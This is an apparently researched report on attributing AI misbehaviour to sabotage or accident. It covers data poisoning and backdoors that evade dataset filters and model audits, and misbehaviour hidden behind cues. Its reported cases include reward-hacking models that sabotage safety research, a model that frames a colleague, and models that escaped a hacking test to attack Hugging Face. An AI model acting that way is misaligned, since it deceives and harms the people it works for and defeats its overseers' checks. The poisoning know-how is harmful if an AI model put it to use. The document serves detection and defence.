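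Another experiment complicates this explanation. The researchers used a steering vector to push a teacher towards the target and left its answers unfiltered. Many answers openly praised the target's values. Some in the Catholic dataset, for example, mentioned God's design. Students trained on these answers named the target or something closely related in less than 20% of cases in most tests, and never in more than 26%. The openly biased data therefore had less effect than the data that looked harmless, so an investigator who ranks datasets by how biased they appear could blame the wrong one.

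### Asking the finished model

The preference was easier to find in the trained model than in its data. The researchers asked each model a few direct questions, such as what its favourite thing was and where its loyalty lay, and another model judged whether anything seemed wrong. The table shows how often it flagged a problem.

| Attack | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 Mini | Gemma-3 | OLMo-2 | Unpoisoned Gemma-3 |
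|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant preference for Reagan | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| Conditional preference for Catholicism | 20% | 10% | 80% | 0% | 10% |

The judge therefore easily detected the simple attack, although its 30% false alarm rate is high and an unpoisoned Gemma-3 is not an ideal control for the other three models. The judge was much worse at identifying what was wrong. Its explanations mentioned Reagan in 40% of evaluations for GPT-4.1 and 30% for Gemma-3, but never for the other two models. Petri, an automated tool in which one model questions another, gave poisoned and unpoisoned models similar scores.

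The second row of the table covers models that favour Catholicism mainly when a prompt mentions Reagan. This conditional version also survived the oracle judge and paraphrasing. Direct questioning still raised suspicions about Gemma-3, but it did little or no better than the control for the other three models, and no explanation mentioned Reagan or Catholicism. Because of results like these, the researchers recommend combining audits with provenance records and comparisons of a model's internals before and after training.

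A conditional preference like this is also weaker evidence of intent than a backdoor with a meaningless trigger. Prompts about the United States also raised the preference for Catholicism, though by less than prompts about Reagan. An investigator who noticed the pattern might reasonably take it for an odd association the model had learned from its training data. The attacker also has less freedom in pairing triggers with preferences, because using Catholicism to trigger a preference for Reagan worked much worse.

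### A large share or a small number

Phantom Transfer needs a lot of poison. Unless stated otherwise, the datasets in these experiments contained only poisoned examples. When the researchers mixed in clean examples, success depended on the percentage that were poisoned. In a test with Gemma-3 and Catholicism, 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000.

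Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found the opposite for backdoors in the Alan Turing Institute's joint study. The researchers pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models proportionally more text. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. It worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so their share of the largest model's training data was

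(250 × 1,680) ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.00016%

Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples also barely affected a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests.

The trigger probably explains the difference. Clean documents almost never contain the trigger phrase, so adding more of them does not undo the model's poisoned response to it. With a constant preference, every clean answer trains the model to write without the preference, so the poison has to outweigh the clean data.

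The amount of poison an attack needs can help an investigator narrow the list of suspects. Almost anyone could put 250 documents on the web, but few people could supply the large part of a fine-tuning dataset needed to give a model a constant preference by this method. Anyone who did would also be likely to leave a contract, an invoice or an upload record. However, a filter could find the trigger and gibberish in the 250 documents, while the Phantom Transfer examples had nothing obvious to search for, so neither study produced poison that was both small in quantity and hard to see.

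The percentage result comes from only one student and one target, with at most 10,000 examples. Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours and did not check whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the full process of turning a model into an assistant. In one of their experiments, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor.

### Finding the dataset without finding the examples

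A bias too faint to detect in any one answer may still show up across a whole dataset. Suppose that the bias shifts each answer slightly along some measurable scale, such as how religious its vocabulary is, and that the shift is a twentieth of the normal spread between answers, σ. A test of one answer at a time would be right only about 51% of the time when half of the answers are poisoned. But chance variation shrinks when many answers are averaged. For 10,000 answers, the shift compared with the uncertainty of the average is

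0.05σ ÷ (σ ÷ √10,000) = 0.05 × 100 = 5

A shift five times as large as the uncertainty is very unlikely to be due to chance. But if only a tenth of the answers came from the biased teacher, the ratio would fall to 0.5, and the shift would be too small to distinguish from noise.

In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) tested this idea on the released datasets and some new ones. They turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, subtracted the numbers for a clean model's answer to the same instruction, and averaged the differences over the dataset. They then found the 20 topics closest to this average, from a list of 780, and checked whether any was related to the hidden target.

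When investigators had a clean version of the teacher for comparison, the method found the right subject for 97% of datasets and wrongly indicated another in 7% of comparisons. When the teacher was unknown, these figures were 57% and 11%, and the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing, fell from 0.83 to 0.46. Knowing which model wrote the data helps a great deal because investigators can subtract that model's usual style.

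The method usually identifies a broad subject. It might show that a dataset leans towards religion but not that the religion is Catholicism, and it sometimes confused Reagan with Stalin. It detects the subject but not the attitude, so a dataset hostile to Catholicism could look much the same as one that favoured it. All the datasets were fully poisoned, and each had only one target. For the purchasing assistant, the method might at best hint that the data relate to technology companies.

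Jürß and Liò also noticed that different teachers expressed the same preference in different vocabulary. GPT-4.1's British dataset was close to words such as "telly" and "bloke", while Gemma-3's was closer to "antiques" and "pub". Such differences might help an investigator guess which model wrote a dataset, although they did not test this. They also report that one of the released Stalin datasets appears to be a copy of another, so the files are worth checking before repeating the experiments.

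Another approach tries to predict a dataset's effect before training. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) averaged a model's internal activations over a dataset and added the result to the same model's activations while it answered questions. Keyword searches and a language-model judge had found nothing wrong with the data. The method predicted that the model would name Reagan in 22% of its answers, up from 9.4%, but after training the figure was 98.4%. For New York City, it predicted a rise from 75.8% to 83%, but training reduced the figure to 3.4%. The researchers also tried several strengths for the added signal and reported the best result. An investigator who didn't already know the answer could not tell which strength to use. The method may still be useful for flagging datasets that need a closer look.

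Tracing the effect to particular examples looks harder. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) tested three gradient-based methods on subliminal learning and found that a method could work well for one model and preference but fail for another, with no clear reason. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to recover an unknown trait by comparing the weight changes from several datasets by the same teacher, but tested it only where teacher and student shared a base model.

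### Asking the teacher again

An investigator could adapt the clean controls into a better test than retraining a different base model, which would reveal little here. If a contractor says he only asked Gemma-3 for short answers, the investigator could give the same instructions to an ordinary copy of Gemma-3, train one student on the new answers and another on the contractor's, and compare the two students. Each training run on an open model took Draganov and colleagues about an hour on one graphics processor, so a company could repeat the comparison several times.

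If only the contractor's data produced the preference, the teacher's normal behaviour would not explain it. Either someone had instructed or altered the teacher, or the contractor had used a different model from the one he named. If both datasets produced it, the teacher probably had the preference already. Nobody appears to have used this comparison as a forensic test, and it requires a provenance record that names the teacher and includes its instructions.

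An attacker could make the test harder by using more than one teacher. When half the answers came from Gemma-3 and half from GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini still named the United Kingdom and Catholicism in 44% of its answers and Reagan in 22%. The investigator would then have to regenerate each part of the data separately.

Even proof that someone instructed the teacher would not show that they intended sabotage. A company preparing an assistant for British customers might tell a teacher to write with affection for Britain, then delete the obvious references because they seemed out of place in answers about physics or cookery. An investigator would also need evidence that whoever gave the instruction expected the preference to reach the student and concealed it from the developer.

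The same difficulty could arise with more harmful behaviour. Most of the Phantom Transfer tests concerned likes and dislikes, although one extension made a model claim to be conscious in 56% of its answers, compared with 16% after clean training. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) trained a model on transcripts of AI agents using software tools and measured how often it leaked confidential information in a simulated workplace. Some of the transcripts included harmful steps, such as shutting down another agent's program.

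| Training data | Leaking rate |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.6% |
| Transcripts with harmful steps | 24.9% |
| The same transcripts with the harmful steps removed | 24.6% |
| Transcripts harmless from the start | 15.5% |

Removing the harmful steps made almost no difference. The model that wrote the transcripts did matter, since harmless transcripts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet led to a leaking rate of 11.0%, compared with 15.5% for those from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The results come from one student model and one test prompt, so they may not hold more widely. The deletions might also have left gaps in the transcripts that affected what the student learned.

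A developer could easily end up with data like these in good faith, by buying a set of transcripts and deleting any harmful steps they found as a precaution. The remaining data might still cause the model to leak secrets, and the deletions would look to an investigator like an attempt to hide evidence.

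## Misbehaviour that arises without an attacker but looks planted

Ordinary training sometimes produces behaviour that looks planted even though nobody has tampered with the data. A simple example is the coin-collecting agent in the video game CoinRun.

### A coin at the end of every level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and training strengthens those that earn a reward. The agent started at the left of each level, had to get past enemies and obstacles, and earned 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the enemies skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

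Even an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes bump into it, so the success rate needs a baseline. *CoinRun* (2023), a later repeat of the experiment, reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small gap may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

Langosco and colleagues name two conditions for this kind of failure. Training has to be varied enough for the agent to become skilful, and there has to be a proxy that correlates with the intended goal during training but not later. Both conditions are common in real tasks, though they don't guarantee that the agent will learn the proxy.

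The researchers also give a way to tell a wrong goal from plain incompetence. An agent is misgeneralizing if it earns little reward in the new situation and

P(its path | it is pursuing some goal) > P(its path | it is following a fixed routine)

Each side of the comparison averages over many possible goals or routines, weighted by how plausible each one is beforehand. In a small grid world, the method gave a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed to an agent that walked to the goal's old position, and about 7% to one that had only memorised a route. The method can also estimate which goal an agent is pursuing, but not how it came to have that goal.

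### The same levels, chosen by a saboteur

Suppose that a saboteur had chosen those levels so that the agent would fail once the coin moved. Training is a calculation, and its result depends only on what goes into it:

trained model = training procedure (data, starting weights, settings, random numbers)

Nobody's intention appears in the brackets. If a saboteur and an honest developer use the same levels and everything else is equal, they get the same agent, down to the last parameter. Every test of the agent's behaviour or weights will then give the same result in both cases. In terms of Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio is exactly 1:

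P(test result | sabotage, data, training) ÷ P(test result | accident, data, training) = 1

The argument proves that an investigator who already knows the data and the training set-up can learn nothing more about intent from the model. If the data are missing, though, the model may be the best evidence of what they contained. The data can also be evidence of intent, because a saboteur is much more likely than an honest developer to produce certain datasets.

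*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which reproduced the experiment, notes that CoinRun puts the coin at the end by default. A developer who kept the default would have nothing to explain. If the game normally scattered its coins, someone would have had to select 100,000 levels that all had the coin at the end. The investigator could then ask who did it and look for messages or notes that gave a reason.

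A saboteur could also get this result by deleting data. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels (2,000 of 100,000) greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. If someone removed such levels from a mixed collection, every remaining level would be genuine and correctly scored, but would fit the wrong goal as well as the right one.

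A traceback that removes suspected examples would fail here, because the agent would improve only if someone restored the missing levels. An investigator might still discover the deletion by comparing the data with an earlier copy or by checking a provenance record that logs removals as well as additions.

### Insecure code and hostile answers

The wrong goal in CoinRun resembles the right one, but emergent misalignment can look like the work of an attacker. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which the assistant always answered programming requests with insecure code that no user had asked for, and gave no warning. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026).

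Two controls helped to isolate the cause. Betley and colleagues trained some models on secure answers to the same requests, and others on the same insecure answers but with users who asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither group became broadly misaligned in the original tests. The researchers suggested that the teaching requests gave the model a non-malicious explanation for the insecure code. An investigator who searched only for unsafe code, as CodeTracer does, would flag both the harmful dataset and the teaching dataset.

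The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked afterwards for their interesting results, but only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. When the prompts resembled a coding task, the rate on the eight questions rose from 20% to 65%. Betley and colleagues also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger, and it misbehaved more broadly only when the trigger was present.

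Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with a larger set of tests. They counted a model as emergently misaligned only if it did significantly worse than a copy trained on secure code, because any fine-tuning can weaken a model's good behaviour somewhat. When given the start of a sentence about being betrayed by a trusted person, the copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code wrote about threatening the person with a gun. The effect appeared in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, showed it in both training runs.

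*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which also used secure-code controls, found a drop in alignment in all four model families it tested. The two results are compatible, since the open models in this study had at least 235 billion parameters. So the effect is real but varies between models, and large models seem the most susceptible.

A developer could cause this misbehaviour innocently by buying programming examples from a careless supplier, although ordinary careless code is not nearly as bad as the experimental dataset, in which every answer was insecure. An investigator who traced the misbehaviour to such a dataset, and perhaps identified the supplier, would still need to find out whether the supplier was hostile or incompetent.

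### Cheating that spreads

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that broad misalignment can also result from reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The company used reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks with known loopholes. Models that learned to use the loopholes then also misbehaved in other situations, for example by sabotaging safety research and cooperating with malicious actors.

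In this kind of training, the model learns from its own attempts, so an investigator who traced the misbehaviour to the training examples would find that the model had written them. The investigator would then have to ask who had written the faulty test. Anthropic's experiments were somewhat artificial, because the company first told the models about the loopholes, either in the prompt or through invented documents in their training data.

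In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) reproduced the set-up with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. The models regularly learned to cheat, but they became broadly misaligned much less consistently. In one test, an assistant at a trading firm could expand its own role by framing a human colleague for breaking financial rules. Two copies of the same small model, with different random seeds, framed the colleague in 65% and 39% of trials.

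Their most extreme examples came from an accident. A configuration mistake combined two set-ups the researchers had meant to run separately, and one resulting model framed the colleague in 71% of trials. Somebody who saw only that model might well suspect that a person had trained it to betray its users. The saved settings would be the best evidence of what had happened.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass by cheating. As a control, they trained other copies on a version without the loopholes. Misalignment rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in runs where they never learned to cheat. After an incident, an investigator could make the same comparison by repairing the tests, retraining the model and checking whether the misbehaviour disappears. If it did, the loophole would be the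 likely cause, but the investigator still wouldn't know whether the person who wrote the test left it there by mistake or on purpose.

People can mistake a model's own misbehaviour for an outsider's attack. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, suffered an unusually automated cyberattack. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. The models had broken out of a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it too first treated the case mainly as a security issue. It later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

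### Misbehaviour behind a cue

Developers can suppress emergent misalignment by diluting the bad data with good data, by training the model on good data afterwards, or by inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting adds a line to the training prompts that presents the bad behaviour as acceptable or expected, which makes the model less likely to generalise from it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński and colleagues found that all three methods can produce a model that passes standard tests but misbehaves when a prompt resembles the bad training data.

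Each model answered eight open-ended questions, with and without a cue. For models trained on insecure code, the cue was usually an instruction to answer inside a programming template, although the questions had nothing to do with programming. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

| Training | Model | Standard test | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
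| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless answers | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that users requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |

Making just a tenth of the training data harmless chat was enough to hide the problem from the standard test. Models trained on data with as little as 5% insecure code still gave some misaligned answers when the cue was present. On some questions, a moderate share of insecure code produced more misalignment than a large one, so an investigator cannot reliably infer the amount of bad data from the severity of the behaviour.

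Later training on good data worked much better than dilution, but the model still misbehaved in 0.41% of its answers when the cue was present, or roughly ten answers out of 2,400. Nearly all of these were to two of the eight questions. This was about ten times the rate without the cue, and the original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Anthropic found a larger gap in its reward-hacking study, where safety training removed the misbehaviour from chat-like tests but left up to 70% of it on some tests in which the model acted as an agent.

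The last row of the table revises one of the original controls. Models trained on insecure code meant for teaching had seemed safe, but GPT-4.1 trained this way misbehaved when the test question also mentioned preparing a class. Models trained on secure code did not, so the wording of the question alone was not the cause. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, with 0.3% of answers misaligned.

Cues can also come from topics other than code. In another test, the researchers trained models on recipes in which only the fish dishes were dangerous. When the fish dishes made up a fifth of the data, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to three ordinary questions, but it gave some when the same questions were set at sea or involved seafood. The rates for these versions ranged from 1.4% for a question about a dinner party to 8.7% for one about being bored on a fishing trip.

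Inoculation prompting produced the least predictable cues. One experiment began with a model that, without inoculation, claimed to be Adolf Hitler in 31% of its answers when the prompt contained an unusual formatting instruction. Most inoculated models rarely or never did this, but the rate rose to nearly 100% when the researchers put the inoculation line back into the prompt. Lines with the opposite meaning could also bring the behaviour back, as could seemingly unrelated lines that shared a few words with the original.

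Inoculation worked better when training was closer to the way Anthropic uses it. Researchers trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with an inoculation line that asked for them. When the test included the same line, 11.6% of the model's answers were misaligned if it had written its own training answers, and 21.6% if another model had. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped, lowering DeepSeek-V3.1's rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Anthropic found that inoculation reduced misalignment by 75% to 90% in its own reinforcement learning, and has begun using it to train Claude. Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit in their models, but Jose and Stastny found one in theirs.

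Dubiński and colleagues worked mostly with small, artificial fine-tuning sets and did not test full reinforcement learning. But the conditions they studied are common in practice, because developers nearly always mix data from several sources and finish with safety training. Deployed models may therefore contain hidden cues of this kind, though nobody knows how many.

### Triggers that nobody planted

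Dubiński and colleagues compare conditional misalignment to a backdoor that the model learned incidentally. A trigger therefore does not prove sabotage, which matters for cases such as the dispute over DeepSeek-R1's insecure code. The useful evidence is how the trigger relates to the training data.

If a purchasing assistant favours one storage company only inside spreadsheets, an investigator can look for training examples in spreadsheet form. An accidental cue like this usually resembles the data that created it, so the investigator can use it to find the responsible files, but not to tell whether anyone intended the behaviour.

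Even a trigger that is a meaningless string of characters can have an innocent origin. Dubiński and colleagues note that developers collect fine-tuning data from different teams and outside suppliers, often in different formats. One supplier might end every example with the same reference code and also supply bad programming examples. The model could then learn to misbehave when a prompt contains that code. Before treating a strange trigger as evidence of sabotage, an investigator should check whether it was part of somebody's normal format.

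Researchers who study image classifiers ran into a similar problem earlier when they found natural backdoors, cues that reliably change a model's answer although nobody planted them. For instance, a classifier may mistake one species of bird for a similar one when the picture contains a small feature of the second. *EX-RAY* (2021) describes a round of TrojAI, a competition to detect backdoored models, in which up to 40% of the 552 clean models had natural backdoors that were hardly distinguishable from planted ones.

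Suppose that a scanner flags every planted backdoor and 40% of clean models. The likelihood ratio for a positive result is

1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5

With the earlier odds of 1 to 50, the new odds would be 2.5 to 50, or a probability of about 5%. Even that may be too high, because *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found at least one natural backdoor in each of the 56 ordinary models it examined. If every clean model has one, merely finding a backdoor does not change the odds. The study attributes these weaknesses mainly to the composition of the training data, which would again point an investigator towards the files.

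Language models can also have natural backdoors. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) lists accidental correlations in the data and overfitting to certain phrases as possible causes. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) describes similar weaknesses in models that work with computer code. Researchers find many natural backdoors only by deliberately searching for inputs that break the model, so the high counts do not mean that ordinary users would often trigger one.

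Looking inside the model may not reveal whether misbehaviour was planted either. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studied models in which researchers had planted harmless triggers that change the language of the answer. The triggers worked largely through the parts of the model that normally control its language. A detector that looks for abnormal internal activity could miss such a backdoor, and finding that a behaviour relies on ordinary mechanisms would not show that it arose by accident.

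### Could a saboteur imitate such a failure?

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have planted a behaviour, shaped it to pass for goal misgeneralization or emergent misalignment, and asked investigators to tell it from a real case. Two studies from autumn 2026 come close. In *OPBackdoor* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), AI inspectors missed a planted behaviour when they could also read the model's innocent-looking reasoning for it, but they detected it by comparing the model's behaviour across several tasks. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Claude model wrote training data that got past a monitor and made a small research model misaligned. The data had to look harmless to the monitor, but the resulting behaviour did not have to look accidental.

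Imitating accidental misbehaviour is easy in one sense. Betley and colleagues created their insecure-code dataset on purpose, and a saboteur who slipped the same dataset into a developer's training would get the same kind of model. By the identical-data argument, no test of the model could expose the saboteur. The difficulty is getting a result that justifies the effort.

An attacker can choose ambiguous data more easily than they can control what a model learns from it. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had learned the colour rather than the shape. Nobody could have known this from the training mazes. In CoinRun, the researchers made the end wall passable, and the agent ran straight through it in all 114 trials. It had learned to keep going right, even though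 the wall had always been next to the coin.

Jose and Stastny give a more recent example of training that had an effect its designers did not intend. They wrote about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, hoping that a model trained on them would not become broadly misaligned when it later learned to cheat. The model endorsed the idea in interviews and when challenged, but it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. On a scale from 0 to 1, its four training runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while the five runs without the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Nine runs can be divided into groups of four and five in 126 ways, so the probability that chance alone would put the four highest scores in the first group is 1 in 126, or about 0.8%.

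These researchers controlled the whole training process and still got the opposite of what they wanted. A saboteur with access to only part of it would be in a weaker position. However, Jose and Stastny did link reward hacking to particular ethical views that the model had not connected with it before. It seems easier to plant a new association than to break an old one, and a liking for a company would probably be a new one.

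The saboteur also depends on other people's decisions. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models had learned 93% of the coding task, on average, before emergent misalignment appeared, so a developer could unknowingly prevent it by stopping training a little early. In the CoinRun case, another contributor could undo most of the sabotage by supplying 2% of the levels with coins in random places. An outsider would need to control nearly all the relevant data, while an insider could argue for keeping the default.

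Even an attacker who successfully imitated accidental misbehaviour would often gain little from it. Praising dictators and giving bad medical advice benefits nobody in particular, and the developer is likely to notice and withdraw the model. That would suit a rival who wanted to delay or discredit the product, so broad misbehaviour does not rule out a motive. But an attacker who wants customers or influence needs more specific misbehaviour. Natural failures seldom favour one company or person, so a model that does so is showing evidence of poisoning.

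A possible exception is the purchasing assistant trained on examples from a year when the storage company actually had the best prices. Suppose a contractor could have drawn the examples from any of five years and picked the only one that favoured the company. An honest contractor choosing at random would pick that year a fifth of the time, while a saboteur would always pick it. The likelihood ratio is therefore 5, which raises the odds of sabotage from 1:50 to 5:50, a probability of about 9%. Nobody appears to have tested this attack on a language model, so it is unclear whether it would work. A few examples from other years might be enough to stop it from working.

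If the contractor had to make three independent choices of this kind to produce the bias, the ratios would multiply to 125 and the probability of sabotage would rise to about 71%. A saboteur therefore does best to rely on a single choice, preferably one where the convenient option is also the default. An honest contractor would usually have made the same choice, so the ratio for that choice would be close to 1.

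## DeepSeek-R1's insecure code: a deployed model with a disputed cause

In November 2025, the American security firm CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, a language model the Chinese company DeepSeek had released that January, wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned people or places that are politically sensitive in China. This looks like a backdoor, since the cue has nothing to do with the programming task, but CrowdStrike doubted that anyone had trained the model to do it. Unlike researchers running a poisoning experiment, who know what they put into the model, nobody outside DeepSeek knows everything that went into R1.

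### What CrowdStrike measured

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test with 50 programming tasks in ten areas of security, including databases and cryptography. The researchers combined each task with 121 contexts. All but one of these added a few words to the system prompt about who the code was for, such as a cybersecurity company in Taiwan. They sent every combination five times, which gave

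50 × 121 × 5 = 30,250 prompts per model

They ran the full model from its published weights, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results.

Another language model judged the security of each answer from 1 to 5. A person scored 85 of the answers as a check, and the judge was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code. Random mistakes by the judge would only make a difference between contexts harder to detect, but the judge could create a false difference if the word "Tibet" in the code affected its scores. Hiding such names from the judge would rule this out.

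With no added context, R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of cases. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate of severe vulnerabilities was 27.2%. The relative rise is

(27.2 − 19) ÷ 19 ≈ 43%

which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%. It also found significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Falun Gong (a spiritual movement banned in China), Uyghurs or Tibet.

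In one answer, R1 wrote payment code for a financial institution in Tibet. The code contained secret values in plain view and was not valid PHP, the language it was supposed to use, yet R1 described it as secure. In a follow-up test, R1 built a website for a Uyghur community with an administration page that anyone could open. Every repeat of this test produced severe flaws, while websites for a football fan club had milder ones.

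R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, which Western models almost always accepted. In some cases, R1 wrote a detailed plan for the code in its reasoning, then answered with a one-line apology. CrowdStrike concluded that the refusals came from the model's weights, because there was no outside filter.

### How much could be chance

In *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, published on the website Lawfare, Uren (2025) suspected CrowdStrike of picking out its most striking results. He pointed out that the company gave a rate for industrial control systems in Tibet but none for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in other settings, and assumed that the missing rates were less dramatic.

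This matters because a large set of comparisons will usually contain a few big differences by luck. Each context had 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 answers and 19% is about 48. If the baseline also comes from 250 answers and R1 has no bias at all, the probability of a rise this large is about 1.5%. Over 120 comparisons, the expected number of such rises is

120 × 0.015 ≈ 2

The calculation is rough, since it treats all the answers as independent, but it makes the Tibet figure weak evidence when taken alone.

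CrowdStrike probably has much better evidence in its own files. Its list of contexts adds up to 121 if the team paired 12 general settings with nine affiliations, counting "none" as an option in both lists, and tested 13 named organisations separately. Tibet would then appear in 12 contexts, with a total of 3,000 answers. With that many answers, a rise of three percentage points would be about three times the standard error, the typical size of chance variation. The significant results for Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong may come from pooled figures like these, but CrowdStrike published neither the size of each effect nor the statistical test it used.

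The baseline is also open to question. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes figures from an earlier Washington Post report on the same research, published in September 2025. For industrial control systems with no place or group named, 22.8% of answers had flaws. Naming Tibet raises that rate by only 4.4 points, or 11 answers in 250, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. Nearly half of the published rise therefore seems to come from the industrial setting. This is an estimate, because the two reports may have counted flaws differently.

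The same article gave a rate of 42.1% when the Islamic State was to run the control system. That gap is harder to attribute to chance, although R1 refused 61% of requests for the group, which would leave only about 98 answers to score.

### An attempt to repeat the result

Anyone can download R1 and run the test themselves. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code* describes an attempt by one researcher, gersonkroiz, and a colleague from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. They compared two of CrowdStrike's political cues with a control on 20 tasks, five times each. They saw no noticeable difference, whether the language model judging the answers scored them from 1 to 5 or gave a yes-or-no rating for a particular flaw. They also saw none in a further 282 test cases, which they checked with an automatic code scanner instead of a language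 model.

The first of these tests was too small to settle much. If the true rates were 19% and 27.2%, an experiment with 100 answers per context would have only about a 28% chance of detecting a statistically significant difference. The chance would be about 64% with 282 answers per context, and reaching the usual target of 80% would take roughly 410. The researchers' scoring also differed from CrowdStrike's. Their judge rated 85% of the code as vulnerable even without a political cue, which left little room for a cue to raise the rate. The researchers warn that they had no security background and that CrowdStrike had left out many details of its method.

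The discrepancy in refusals is harder to explain, because counting refusals requires no judgement about security. In one set of programming problems, the researchers told R1 that it was working for a Falun Gong company and promoting the movement's ideology. R1 did the work, and began to refuse only when they added that the company was affiliated with a terrorist group. CrowdStrike used a much milder description and got refusals in 45% of cases. The difference in tasks may explain the discrepancy.

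Another possible reason is that copies of R1 do not all behave alike. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to 100 questions on topics sensitive in China. R1's answers differed consistently from those of a mostly Western group of models, but those of a copy hosted by Amazon did not. A replication therefore has to use the same copy of the model as well as the same prompts.

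### Deliberate training, politics or poor code

CrowdStrike wrote that it lacked the information to determine the cause. DeepSeek had not commented when the first figures came out, according to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, and no later reply appears to be public. China's government has defended the company on other grounds, objecting when US civilian agencies were told to remove DeepSeek's products, according to Associated Press' *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026).

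Some readers still inferred that the flaws were intentional. *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025), published by the Washington think tank FDD, argues that poor training data cannot explain the flaws because R1 added them only after it had finished reasoning. However, CrowdStrike described R1 finishing its reasoning first only in the cases where it refused requests, not in those where it wrote insecure code.

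Deliberate training would explain why the affected groups are ones that Beijing opposes, but several other findings count against it. A saboteur who wanted Falun Gong to run unsafe software would have no reason to make the model refuse nearly half of the group's requests. Code that doesn't run is also a poor way to get a hidden flaw into somebody's system. The highest rate of insecure code was for the Islamic State, which Western governments oppose too, and Tom's Hardware reports that the safest code went to American clients. The small size of the bias is weaker evidence against sabotage, since an attacker who wanted the bias to look accidental might prefer a mild effect.

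CrowdStrike thought the insecure code was more likely a side effect of political training. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", so DeepSeek may have trained R1 to follow the government's positions. R1 could then have learned to associate certain names with something bad, and this could have made its code less secure when those names appeared in a prompt. CrowdStrike suggested that this was emergent misalignment. However, the original emergent misalignment experiments showed the reverse effect, in which training models on insecure code led them to express hostile opinions. Nobody has shown that political training makes R1 write insecure code.

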